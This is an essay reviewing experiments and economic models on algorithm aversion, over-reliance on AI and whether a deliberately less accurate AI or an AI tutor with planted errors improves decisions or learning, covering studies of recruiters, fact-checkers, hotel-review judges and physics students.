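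People moved furthest when the AI contradicted something they were confident about, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. This may be partly because a confident person who disagrees with the AI has further to move. Still, seven points is a modest shift. A tutor's answer can influence a student without her adopting it, and counting only changes to her final answer would miss that influence.

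### The kind of error matters as well as the number

People judge a machine against themselves, so the same error rate can look good on one task and bad on another. In one of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people a bonus for any prediction within 20 percentiles. These people chose the model less often than people with stricter rules. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves.

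Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, studied this with psychology students, who were told that their aid was 70% accurate. The students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, or which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Working alone, a typical student could get about 95% of the easier items right but only about 52% of the harder ones, barely better than chance. Students ignored the aid for the easier items and relied on it for the harder ones.

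This selective use is sensible, but it makes it hard to judge a tutor by how much students use it. If the tutor works, students get better at the subject and need it less, so in a usage log they look the same as students who have given up on it.

People don't always compare themselves with a machine so sensibly. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people looked at students' grades and guessed who had made the honours roll. The experimenters gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and told some of them that people who try to beat it do much worse. Most people still deviated from the rule, and scored lower than if they had followed it. They deviated more when they received feedback, which would have shown them each time the rule failed, among other things.

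Unlike these two experiments, a 2006 study by Poornima Madhavan and colleagues compared an aid that fails on easy questions with one that fails on hard questions. It found that failures on tasks people could easily do themselves damaged trust in the aid more. This makes sense if people take a mistake on an easy task as evidence about everything else. A student who sees a chatbot get 7 × 8 wrong has a reason to doubt its calculus, even though language models can fail at simple things and succeed at difficult ones.

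This complicates the idea of planting errors in easy topics, where students can catch them and they do little harm, because the errors students are most likely to catch may also be the most likely to make them reject the chatbot. Dr. K's early lies were obvious, but his students knew he was lying on purpose, so they had no reason to think he was bad at finance. A student who doesn't know an error is deliberate may reasonably conclude that the chatbot is bad at maths.

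Whether a machine seems able to learn may also matter. In four of their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare the model with humans. People credited the model with weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people expect a machine to repeat an error forever, they can infer more about its future performance from one error than they could about a colleague's from the same error.

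Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, and that highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduces their aversion to it. A tutor that accepts a student's correction and gets the next similar question right might therefore lose less trust than one that repeats the error. A designer who plants the errors can make the tutor improve in this way.

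But the improvement would be staged, as it was in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, and it could teach students that an AI is safe to trust after one correction.

### Practice at finding errors may lower reliance without improving it

Practice at finding an AI's errors might teach students when to trust it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a similar idea with 234 people in *To Err Is AI!*. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's verdict, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

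The training consisted of eight more reviews. For each one, people said whether the AI was right, corrected its highlighting and then found out how they had done. One group saw the AI's good answers first, another saw its bad answers first, and a third saw a random mixture. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, with no feedback.

He and colleagues hoped that people would get better at telling good advice from bad. They measured this by looking only at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. These are the results for the three trained groups together, and for the group that saw the AI's bad answers first:

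| | All trained groups, before | After | Bad answers first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Combined accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

After the training, people rejected more of the AI's correct advice and were no better at resisting its wrong advice. The training may have made them more suspicious of the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

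The experiment doesn't show that the training caused the change in reliance. He and colleagues found no significant difference in that change among the four groups, including the control group. People may just have grown tired, or more set in their own methods, during sessions that averaged about 51 minutes.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the order of the errors matters. He and colleagues warn designers against a bad first impression, and the group that saw the bad answers first did have the largest fall in reliance. But that group also started with the highest reliance, so it had more room to fall, and the groups with different orders didn't differ significantly. It's still plausible that early errors do lasting damage, as other researchers have reported.

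Another, simpler explanation for any fall in reliance is that the training made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was right on 80% of the ordinary reviews but on only four of the eight training reviews, and people learned whether it was right only on the training reviews. Someone who generalised from those would conclude that the AI was no better than chance and would be right to rely on it less. Any exercise built from an AI's errors has this problem, because including enough errors to be useful makes the AI look worse than it is.

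People's stated opinion of the AI barely changed. Over the whole experiment, they guessed that it had been right on about 58% of reviews, when it had been right on 80%, and their estimate was already that low before the training began. They also thought they did better with the AI's advice than the AI did alone, although their accuracy with its advice averaged 64%. Many of them needed to learn that the AI was better than they thought, but the training gave them practice at finding its faults.

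More specific information seems to work better. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was 80% accurate. For each prediction, one group also saw how accurate the AI was for similar people. This group became better at judging when to follow the AI, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that the extra information was misleading for half of the AI's errors.

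Behzad and colleagues told people where the AI was weak, while He and colleagues mostly gave them a general sense that it was weak. Behzad's participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which may have helped. A tutor could combine these approaches by having students work out which topics it gets wrong. Students would still practice looking for errors, and they would learn something more useful than general distrust. This would only work if the errors followed a pattern instead of being planted at random.

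### Measuring both failures in the same people

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared over-reliance and under-reliance among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under with some university education. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right.

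Their main comparison covers the easier pictures on which the AI gave advice. They classed 45.1% of the public's decisions as rejecting correct advice and 9.0% as following wrong advice. For the cadets, the figures were 44.4% and 3.9%. They conclude that both groups were much more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that the cadets were better than the public only at resisting bad advice.

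The 45% figure can't be taken at face value. It is a share of all these decisions, including those where the AI was wrong. If the AI was right about half the time, people would have had to reject its correct advice in roughly nine cases out of ten. That is hard to believe because the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so they would often have agreed with the AI from the start.

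The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice whenever they didn't change their answer. A cadet who said "friendly", learned that the AI agreed and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The figures for wrong advice are more informative, because following it meant changing an answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. Training may explain the difference, as they suggest, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used a chatbot in between.

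The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI or analyst was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. If students are more like the public, they may check a tutor's answers about as much no matter how reliable their teacher says it is.

To learn whether the cadets recognized bad advice or just resisted all advice, Kahn and colleagues would need to count only the cases where a cadet and the AI disagreed, as He and colleagues did. In the hotel review experiment, before any training, people who started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right one 62% of the time, and people who started with a right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 36% of the time. Both failures were common in the same group, so a designer can't assume that users who reject a lot of good advice won't be misled by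 bad advice.

### Would students give up on AI altogether?

The studies measure different kinds of rejection:

| Study | What people could do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Bet on the model or on a person | Giving up one system |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016 | The same, sometimes with adjustments | Giving up one system |
| Logg and colleagues | Mostly, give advice more or less weight | Rejecting one answer |
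| Liang and colleagues | Use or ignore advice on each item | Rejecting one answer |
| He and colleagues | Keep or change each answer | Rejecting one answer |
| Behzad and colleagues | Follow or overrule each prediction | Rejecting one answer |
| Kovach and colleagues | Move towards or away from each recommendation | Rejecting one answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | Keep or change each answer | Rejecting one answer |

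None of these studies measures whether people give up on AI in general. Even giving up one system only meant using something else for one to 20 predictions in the same session. Nobody checked whether the people who bet against the business school model later had less trust in other systems, such as a satnav.

The closest evidence comes from Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, who reported in 2023 that people who learn about one government algorithm's failure tend to expect other algorithms to fail too, and that they generalise less from a human official's failure. This suggests that a bad AI tutor could damage a student's opinion of AI in general. But these people were reading about algorithms they didn't use themselves, and a student who uses several chatbots every day has much more evidence to draw on.

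To test whether a flawed tutor makes students reject AI in general, a researcher could give students either a flawed tutor or an accurate one for a term. Some weeks later, the researcher could set them an unrelated task with a different AI available, without telling them how accurate it is. If students who had the flawed tutor refused to open the new AI, they would have rejected more than the tutor itself. The flawed tutor would have worked as intended if they used the new AI but checked its answers more carefully than the other students did. The researcher couldn't distinguish these outcomes with a questionnaire about trust, because students might report trusting AI less in either case.

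The researcher should also record which other AIs students use during the term. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, someone who rejected the model had to rely on a person who was worse at the task. A student who rejects a school's flawed tutor in 2026 can switch to a nearly perfect chatbot on her phone. That would be a sensible choice, but she would again be using an AI that gives her little reason to check its answers. The school's records would show only that she had stopped logging in to the tutor.

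## Can a less accurate AI lead to better decisions?

In some economists' models, giving people a less accurate AI leads to better decisions. People put in less effort as their AI improves, and this can reduce accuracy more than the better AI raises it. These models concern decisions at work, so they measure how accurate the worker and the AI are together, not whether the worker learns. Even for decisions, they support a deliberately flawed AI less than they first seem to.

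### Why an employer might want a worse AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) describes an employer who needs to pick a project with help from a worker and an AI. One project is the employer's favourite, one is the worker's favourite, and one would be terrible for both. At first, nobody knows which is which.

The employer's favourite project is worth *B* to the employer. The worker's favourite is worth *b* to the worker but only *αB* to the employer, so *α* measures how well their interests match. The AI works out which project is which with probability *E*, its capability. The worker does so with probability *e*, which rises with effort, but effort is a burden.

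Suppose the AI has the final say. If it identifies the projects, it picks the employer's favourite. If it fails, the employer accepts the worker's suggestion, provided the worker has one. The employer's average payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB*

The worker's effort matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. A more capable AI therefore gives the worker less reason to try, so *e* falls as *E* rises.

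In the simplest case, *B* and *b* are both 1 and effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The worker then chooses *e* = 1 − *E*, and the employer gets *E* + *α*(1 − *E*)². If *α* is 0.8:

| AI capability (*E*) | Worker's effort (*e*) | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

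An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time leaves the employer worse off than no AI at all. The payoff gets back to 0.80 only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time. If the employer's and worker's interests matched perfectly (*α* = 1), no imperfect AI would be worth having.

The employer's payoff still dips when the worker makes the final decision. The worker has more reason to try, but can still fall back on a decent AI. If the worker also gets 80% of the full benefit from the employer's favourite project, the employer's payoff falls from 0.80 with no AI to 0.67 at *E* = 0.4, and recovers only at *E* = 0.8.

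Athey and colleagues name two kinds of AI that an employer might deliberately make worse. An "unreliable" AI has the final say, but the employer keeps it less capable than it could be so that the worker keeps trying. An "antagonistic" AI advises a worker who has the final say, and it sometimes recommends projects that the worker particularly dislikes. The worker then puts in more effort to avoid being left with the AI's choice. This can benefit the employer if the bad recommendations hurt the worker sufficiently more than they hurt the employer.

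Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives an example of antagonism. A hiring manager who prefers people like himself gets an unbiased AI that recommends other people. He now reads every application to argue for the candidates he likes. He works harder, but partly to defend his bias, so more effort doesn't always lead to better decisions.

The dip also depends on how good the worker is without the AI. Suppose the worker cares half as much about the project (*b* = 0.5) and so finds the answer only half the time when working alone. The employer's payoff is then *E* + 0.4(1 − *E*)², which keeps rising as the AI improves, from 0.40 with no AI to 0.53 at *E* = 0.375 and 0.78 at *E* = 0.75. In this version of the model, a better AI can lower the employer's payoff only if the worker alone delivers more than half of what a perfect AI would. Many students are below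 that level in a subject they have just started.

### When checking always works

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents another model, of hiring. A recruiter decides whether a candidate is good, with help from a machine that gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The machine's precision is *a*. When *a* = 1, the scores are random. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores cluster near 0.

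If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

*s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can act on this probability or examine the application. Examining it always shows whether the candidate is good, but lowers the recruiter's utility by *C*, where a correct decision adds 1. If *C* is 0.2, examining is worthwhile whenever the candidate's chance of being good is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the machine.

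The recruiter therefore makes a mistake only when the machine is confident and wrong. The recruiter rejects a candidate unseen if the score is below *t* = 1/(1 + 4^(1/(*a*−1))), the score at which the odds against the candidate are exactly four to one. A good candidate scores below *t* with probability *t*^*a*, and a bad candidate scores above 1 − *t* with the same probability, so the combined error rate is *t*^*a*. For example, if *a* = 2, then *t* is 0.2 and the error rate is 0.2² = 4%.

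| Precision (*a*) | Machine's accuracy alone | Applications the recruiter examines | Combined accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

Combined accuracy is lowest when the machine is about 80% accurate on its own. The recruiter would need a machine that is more than 96% accurate to do better than with the 65% machine.

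The last column rises throughout, so the recruiter always prefers a more accurate machine. The employer may not, because the employer benefits from the recruiter's effort without having to make it. A teacher would have more reason than this employer to prefer a less accurate machine, since effort is much of what the teacher wants from a student. But if only effort mattered, the best machine in the table would be the useless one, and the student could work alone. A flawed tutor has to offer something else, such as explanations, to be better than no tutor.

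The left side of the curve is high only because Dell'Acqua assumes that examining an application always gives the right answer, which he acknowledges is a simplification. He argues that if effort improved decisions without making them perfect, the curve would be J-shaped. It would still dip, but a very precise machine would be better than a useless one.

The machine's scores also show the recruiter which cases are doubtful. A chatbot that presents its planted errors as confidently as its correct answers doesn't help its users in this way. Suppose the machine gave only a yes or no, and the recruiter knew its overall accuracy. If examining an application took the same effort as before, the recruiter would examine every application when the machine was less than 80% accurate and none when it was more accurate. Combined accuracy would drop suddenly from 100% to 80% as the machine passed that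 threshold.

Dell'Acqua also proves that algorithm aversion improves decisions in his model. Someone who underrates the machine examines more applications, and examining never does harm. If a recruiter believed that the 94% machine was only 75% accurate, combined accuracy would be 99.8%. Among the machines in the table, which the recruiter judges correctly, only the useless one gives a higher combined accuracy. So even in a model that favours bad AI, making people doubt a good AI works better than giving them a moderately bad one. Dell'Acqua notes that his assumptions exclude the case where the machine is more accurate than the person, which is the usual case with a student and a modern chatbot.

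### The middle is the worst place to be

Both curves are U-shaped, so a moderately flawed AI leads to the worst decisions. An employer choosing from the whole range should pick either a very good AI or a very bad one.

A designer who starts with a very accurate AI would have to make it much less accurate to improve decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a 97% accurate machine gives combined accuracy of 98.8%. Reducing the machine's accuracy to 80% lowers combined accuracy to 95.6%, and the machine's accuracy would have to fall to about 64% to bring combined accuracy back to 98.8%. Since the best models now get at least 97% right on much school material, a teacher who cared only about correct answers should use the best one.

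Neither worked example contains the "sweet spot" that Stanford HAI describes, where an unreliable AI makes enough bad decisions to keep people alert. In Athey and colleagues' simple case, an employer with a poor AI does best by making it useless, which is an argument for having no AI.

A less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if people abruptly stop checking its answers once it reaches a certain accuracy. In the earlier example, checking exposed only half the errors, and people stopped at 80% accuracy. They end up with 90% of the answers right if the AI is just below that point, but only 80% if it is just above. An AI slightly under 80% accurate would therefore beat one between 80% and 90% accurate, but not one that is 97% accurate.

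An intermediate accuracy would also be best if people abandoned a poor AI and gave up on the task as well. But if they just did the work themselves, that would count as a success in these models.

### Does a better AI have to make things worse?

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) finds that a better AI never reduces output as long as people judge its ability correctly. In the paper's model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and spends any time saved on further projects. Each project takes time to set up, then the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result. If the AI fails with probability *f* and the worker reviews for *t* hours, the project fails with probability *f* × exp(−*t*). Longer reviews fix more failures but leave time for fewer projects.

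For example, suppose the worker has 100 hours and setting up a project takes one. Without AI, the worker does best by spending 69 minutes on each project after setup, which gives about 32 successes from 47 attempts. An AI that succeeds 26% of the time on its own lets the worker cut this to 41 minutes and get about 37 successes from 59 attempts.

A worker who thinks the same AI succeeds half the time sees no point in reviewing its work. That worker attempts 100 projects and succeeds in only 26, fewer than with no AI. A worker who thinks the AI is useless still spends 69 minutes on each project and succeeds in 36. Compared with rating this AI accurately, overrating it loses 11 successes and underrating it loses about one.

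Qi and Wang show that if people overrate AI badly enough, improving it can reduce output at some levels of quality. If people underrate it, improving it still helps, though less than it could. This differs from Dell'Acqua's result that underrating a machine is harmless, because Qi and Wang's worker could have spent the extra checking time on another project. Whether a student has a better use for that time depends on what the teacher wants. A student who saves ten minutes on an algebra problem might do another one or might stop working.

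An employer can also pay for effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models why people sometimes follow an AI even when they would do better alone. Suppose someone would be right 85% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and each answer wins or loses a dollar. Working alone then earns ten cents more per answer on average, so anyone who would give up more than ten cents to avoid the effort will sensibly follow the AI. Its proposed remedy is a bonus for independent decisions.

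Paying workers only for correct answers gets more expensive as the AI they check gets more accurate. If a check costs a worker a dollar's worth of effort and always exposes an error, the bonus for each correct answer has to exceed $10 to make checking a 90% accurate AI worthwhile, and $100 for a 99% accurate one. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people working grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%. Making the AI less accurate would reduce the bonus needed, but the employer would have more errors to catch.

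### The recruiters who had a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing site. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on maths ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

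Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told them in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which the recruiters got no feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

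The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of each AI's effect:

| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The 75% group's share of correct decisions was only one percentage point higher than the 85% group's, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The experiment's well-known finding, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, has clearer support from a score that also counted recruiters' confidence and gave the most points for being right and extremely confident. Even that evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which other factors he adjusted for).

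The effect on time was much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which supports the claim that a worse AI makes people work harder. However, they didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they may have spent some of that time deciding whether to believe the AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% group would have done better to copy the AI every time, since they scored about 74% and the AI alone scored 85%. The figures imply that they overruled the AI on about 26 of every 100 applications, and that it was right on about 18 of those. They may have been less attentive than the 75% group, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Even the group with the perfect AI overruled it on 15% of applications, although their instructions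 said it was right more than 99% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the 75% group must have overruled about 95% of the AI's mistakes, since they were right 75% of the time while following a 75% accurate AI on only 53% of applications. The 85% group overruled about half. If that is correct, it's much stronger evidence of vigilance than the headline result. But it's hard to believe, because the 75% group could judge only 72% of applications correctly without help. One of these measures may not measure what it appears to.

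Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Among those who said they had considerable experience, the 75% AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. The groups were small and the estimates imprecise, so this difference could be chance too. If it is real, a flawed AI mainly helps people who already know how to do the task, which is bad news for teaching. Beginners gained more from the perfect AI than experienced recruiters did (17 points against 11).

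He also writes that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved, but in his results the 75% group's advantage over recruiters without AI didn't grow. It was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

Collins doubts that the main finding would replicate. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". He suspects that the numbers had no effect and the wording may have had some. If so, describing a good AI less flatteringly might make people more alert without making the AI any worse.

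The study was still a working paper when Collins wrote about it in December 2024. In 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* described it as foundational research and still cited the 2022 working paper. The article calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for the accuracy of their decisions.

### The fact-checkers who did better with more information

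*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a much larger experiment and directly contrasts its results with the case for a less informative AI that both models support. The researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each person judged 30 statements and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

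People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The models predict this loss of effort. But people were more accurate when the AI was more confident in either direction. They judged about 62% of statements correctly when the AI's estimate was 50%, 73% when it was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%.

These figures can show what would happen with a less informative AI. When one statement is rated 24% and another 81%, people who see these estimates get an average of 76% right. An AI that couldn't tell the two statements apart would rate both at about 52%, and people would get about 63% right. The team found no sign that vaguer estimates would help anywhere in the range.

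They then tested this on another 2,000 people, who worked under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People see the exact estimates | 72.3% |
| People see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

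Seeing the exact estimates reduced people's effort by 9% to 11%, depending on the measure, but raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Making the estimates rougher didn't significantly change accuracy. An employer could use a simpler display without losing much accuracy, but would have no reason to expect it to improve decisions.

The lost effort mattered little because it had added little accuracy. In Dell'Acqua's model, someone who makes an effort is always right, whereas these people got only 69% right when they worked hardest. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made people's own judgement about 0.1 points less accurate on average, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated as very likely false. A worse AI can improve decisions only if the extra effort it brings out is productive. Extra effort might help radiologists checking a scan, but it apparently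 does little for people looking up unfamiliar facts in under a minute.

The team also predicted how people would do with a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because when the team checked 20 of its supposed errors, the official answer was wrong or unclear in 12 of them. They estimate that people who saw its assessments would get 83% right, compared with 74% for people who saw GPT-4o's. If so, people would benefit greatly from the better AI, but would still do worse than the AI alone.

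That prediction assumes that people treat an estimate of 90% the same way whichever AI produces it. If people became less careful because they had come to trust GPT-5.6 Sol in general, the prediction would be too optimistic. Everyone used the same underlying AI, so the experiment couldn't detect that kind of complacency. The experiment also only used an AI that honestly reports how uncertain it is, whereas an AI with planted errors might report 95% confidence in something false.

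Moehring has described another way a less accurate AI could help, unrelated to effort. In an earlier study, giving radiologists access to an AI didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. One reason was that the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence when it was partly based on what they had already seen. *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, reports his suggestion that a slightly weaker AI trained on different information could sometimes be a better partner.

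Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right. One AI gets 90 right, but the doctor also misses the ten it misses, so no disagreement prompts the doctor to recheck them. Another AI gets only 85 right, but all 15 of its mistakes are in cases the doctor gets right. The doctor and this AI disagree on 35 cases, and one of them is right each time, so the doctor could get all 100 right by carefully investigating the disagreements. The less accurate AI is the better partner because it gets right every case the doctor misses. Planting errors in the more accurate AI would lower its accuracy to 85% without helping it with the ten cases that it and the doctor both miss.

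None of these experiments tested what people could do without the AI afterwards. Dell'Acqua's came closest, because his recruiters judged four applications alone at the start. If they had also judged some alone at the end, he could have compared how much each group had improved. But four more applications each would have been too few. With about 45 recruiters in a group, the difference between two groups' final scores would have had a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, and the gap between the groups with imperfect AIs was only one point.

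## Can an AI that is often wrong still teach?

A teaching experiment has to specify what the AI was supposed to teach and test what people can do afterwards without the AI. Learning a subject is different from learning to check an AI, because a student could learn mechanics from a chatbot and still believe everything the next chatbot tells her.

### The physics trial

Weijers and colleagues ran the trial closest to the idea of a fallible tutor. They told physics students that their AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. The trial enrolled 165 students and took place in the lab sessions of an introductory course at a North American university. The students first took a 30-question test written to match the Force Concept Inventory, a standard mechanics test whose wrong options correspond to common misconceptions.

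A website then showed each student the questions they had missed again, one at a time, and asked for the reasoning behind each wrong answer. Half of the students, chosen at random, discussed that question with GPT-4o for three rounds. The other half discussed a question about a historical figure in physics with the AI for three rounds. After up to 40 minutes, everyone took the original Force Concept Inventory without the AI.

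The researchers dropped students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141:

| | Discussed physics history (71 students) | Discussed their mistakes (70 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Score after | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Normalised gain | 27.6% | 47.9% |

Normalised gain is the share of the available improvement that students achieved. (The formula in the paper, applied to these averages, gives 23% and 46%, so the reported figures are presumably averages of individual students' gains.)

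The history group improved by 11 points without discussing any mechanics. The second test may have been easier, and the students had already taken it about two months earlier, though without getting the answers. Explaining their mistakes may have helped too. The benefit of discussing the mistakes with the AI is therefore the 10.5-point gap between the groups, or about three questions out of 30.

That is a good result for 40 minutes, especially as these misconceptions had persisted through half a semester of ordinary teaching. The students also took the final test unaided, but they took it straight after the discussions, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later.

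### The tutor had the answer key

GPT-4o got 59% of the first test right when it worked alone, but it didn't have to solve the problems in the discussions. Its instructions contained the question, the correct answer, the student's answer and a summary of the student's reasoning, and its job was to persuade the student of the correct answer. The trial therefore doesn't show that an AI with 60% accuracy can teach physics.

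Six physics graduate students graded all 822 discussions, with one grader for each. The AI explained the key concept clearly in 55% of them, touched on it in 25%, missed it in 9% and explained it wrongly in 11%. About 20% of the discussions contained at least one definite error, and 36% contained at least one ambiguous or misleading statement. The 20% rate of definite errors is high for a tutor with an answer key, but well below the 40% that the warning suggested.

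The trial also tested only one level of accuracy. Weijers and colleagues used GPT-4o at full strength and found that discussing your mistakes with a fallible AI worked better than discussing the history of physics with it. They didn't test whether a more accurate AI would have done better or worse, or whether a printed sheet of correct answers would have done as well. They suggest that a more accurate AI "might simply be better at teaching", and that this could matter more for students who already know most of the material. OpenAI's o3, which they tested after the trial, scored 83% on the first test, so it was an obvious candidate for a comparison. They also had no group that used the same tutor without the 40% notice, so they can't isolate the notice's effect.

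The most interesting claim Weijers and colleagues make is that the quality of the AI's explanations didn't matter. Each question on the first test had a partner on the second that covered the same concept. Students did about equally well on the partner question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly, barely or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues infer that the discussion itself helped, rather than the content of the explanation. If that were true, it would greatly strengthen the case for planting errors, because students would learn about as much from a wrong explanation as from a clear one.

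I don't think the data can show that bad explanations are harmless. Nobody randomised the quality of the explanations, so good and bad ones may have gone to different students. The graders noticed that the AI tended to get sidetracked when students asked probing questions. If stronger students ask more of those questions, they would get more of the bad explanations and still do well on the test, which would hide any harm. Only about 93 discussions explained the key concept wrongly, so the comparison with the clear ones has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. A bad explanation could have removed most of the tutor's benefit without producing a detectable difference in scores. A student may also have picked up the right answer from a discussion that gave the wrong reason for it.

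The students did not seem especially critical either. The graders judged that they rejected the AI's explanation in 7.6% of discussions. Even if every explanation they rejected was wrong, they still accepted about a third of the wrong ones. In 6% of discussions, they seemed to end up misunderstanding the concept. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* also found that most participants struggled to spot a chatbot's factual errors, even with access to reading materials and the internet, and that the errors they missed harmed their learning.

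### Tutors that contradict each other

Psychologists at the University of Memphis and elsewhere built computer tutors that deliberately told students false things. They theorized that confusion makes people stop and think. Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman, Reinhard Pekrun and Art Graesser set out this theory in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), with the condition that the confusion has to be "appropriately induced, regulated, and resolved".

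In these experiments, a student and two animated characters discussed whether a piece of research was any good. In one example, people who took a new diet pill lost ten pounds in a month, while people who took nothing lost no weight. The comparison group should have taken a dummy pill. The characters gave their opinions and then asked the student to decide. Sometimes both characters were right, sometimes they disagreed, and sometimes both were wrong.

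Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, sums up three experiments in which two characters, a tutor and a fellow student, sometimes contradicted each other. The contradictions confused people, and those who were confused did better on later tests than people who had heard two correct opinions. People who heard a contradiction but weren't confused got no such benefit.

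Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the experiment with two student characters, a woman and a man, and published enough detail to help explain this pattern. Each of 32 undergraduates had one discussion of each type, then had to find the flaw in new studies that differed only superficially from the earlier ones. The table shows the share who found the flaw, grouped by how confused they said they had been. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

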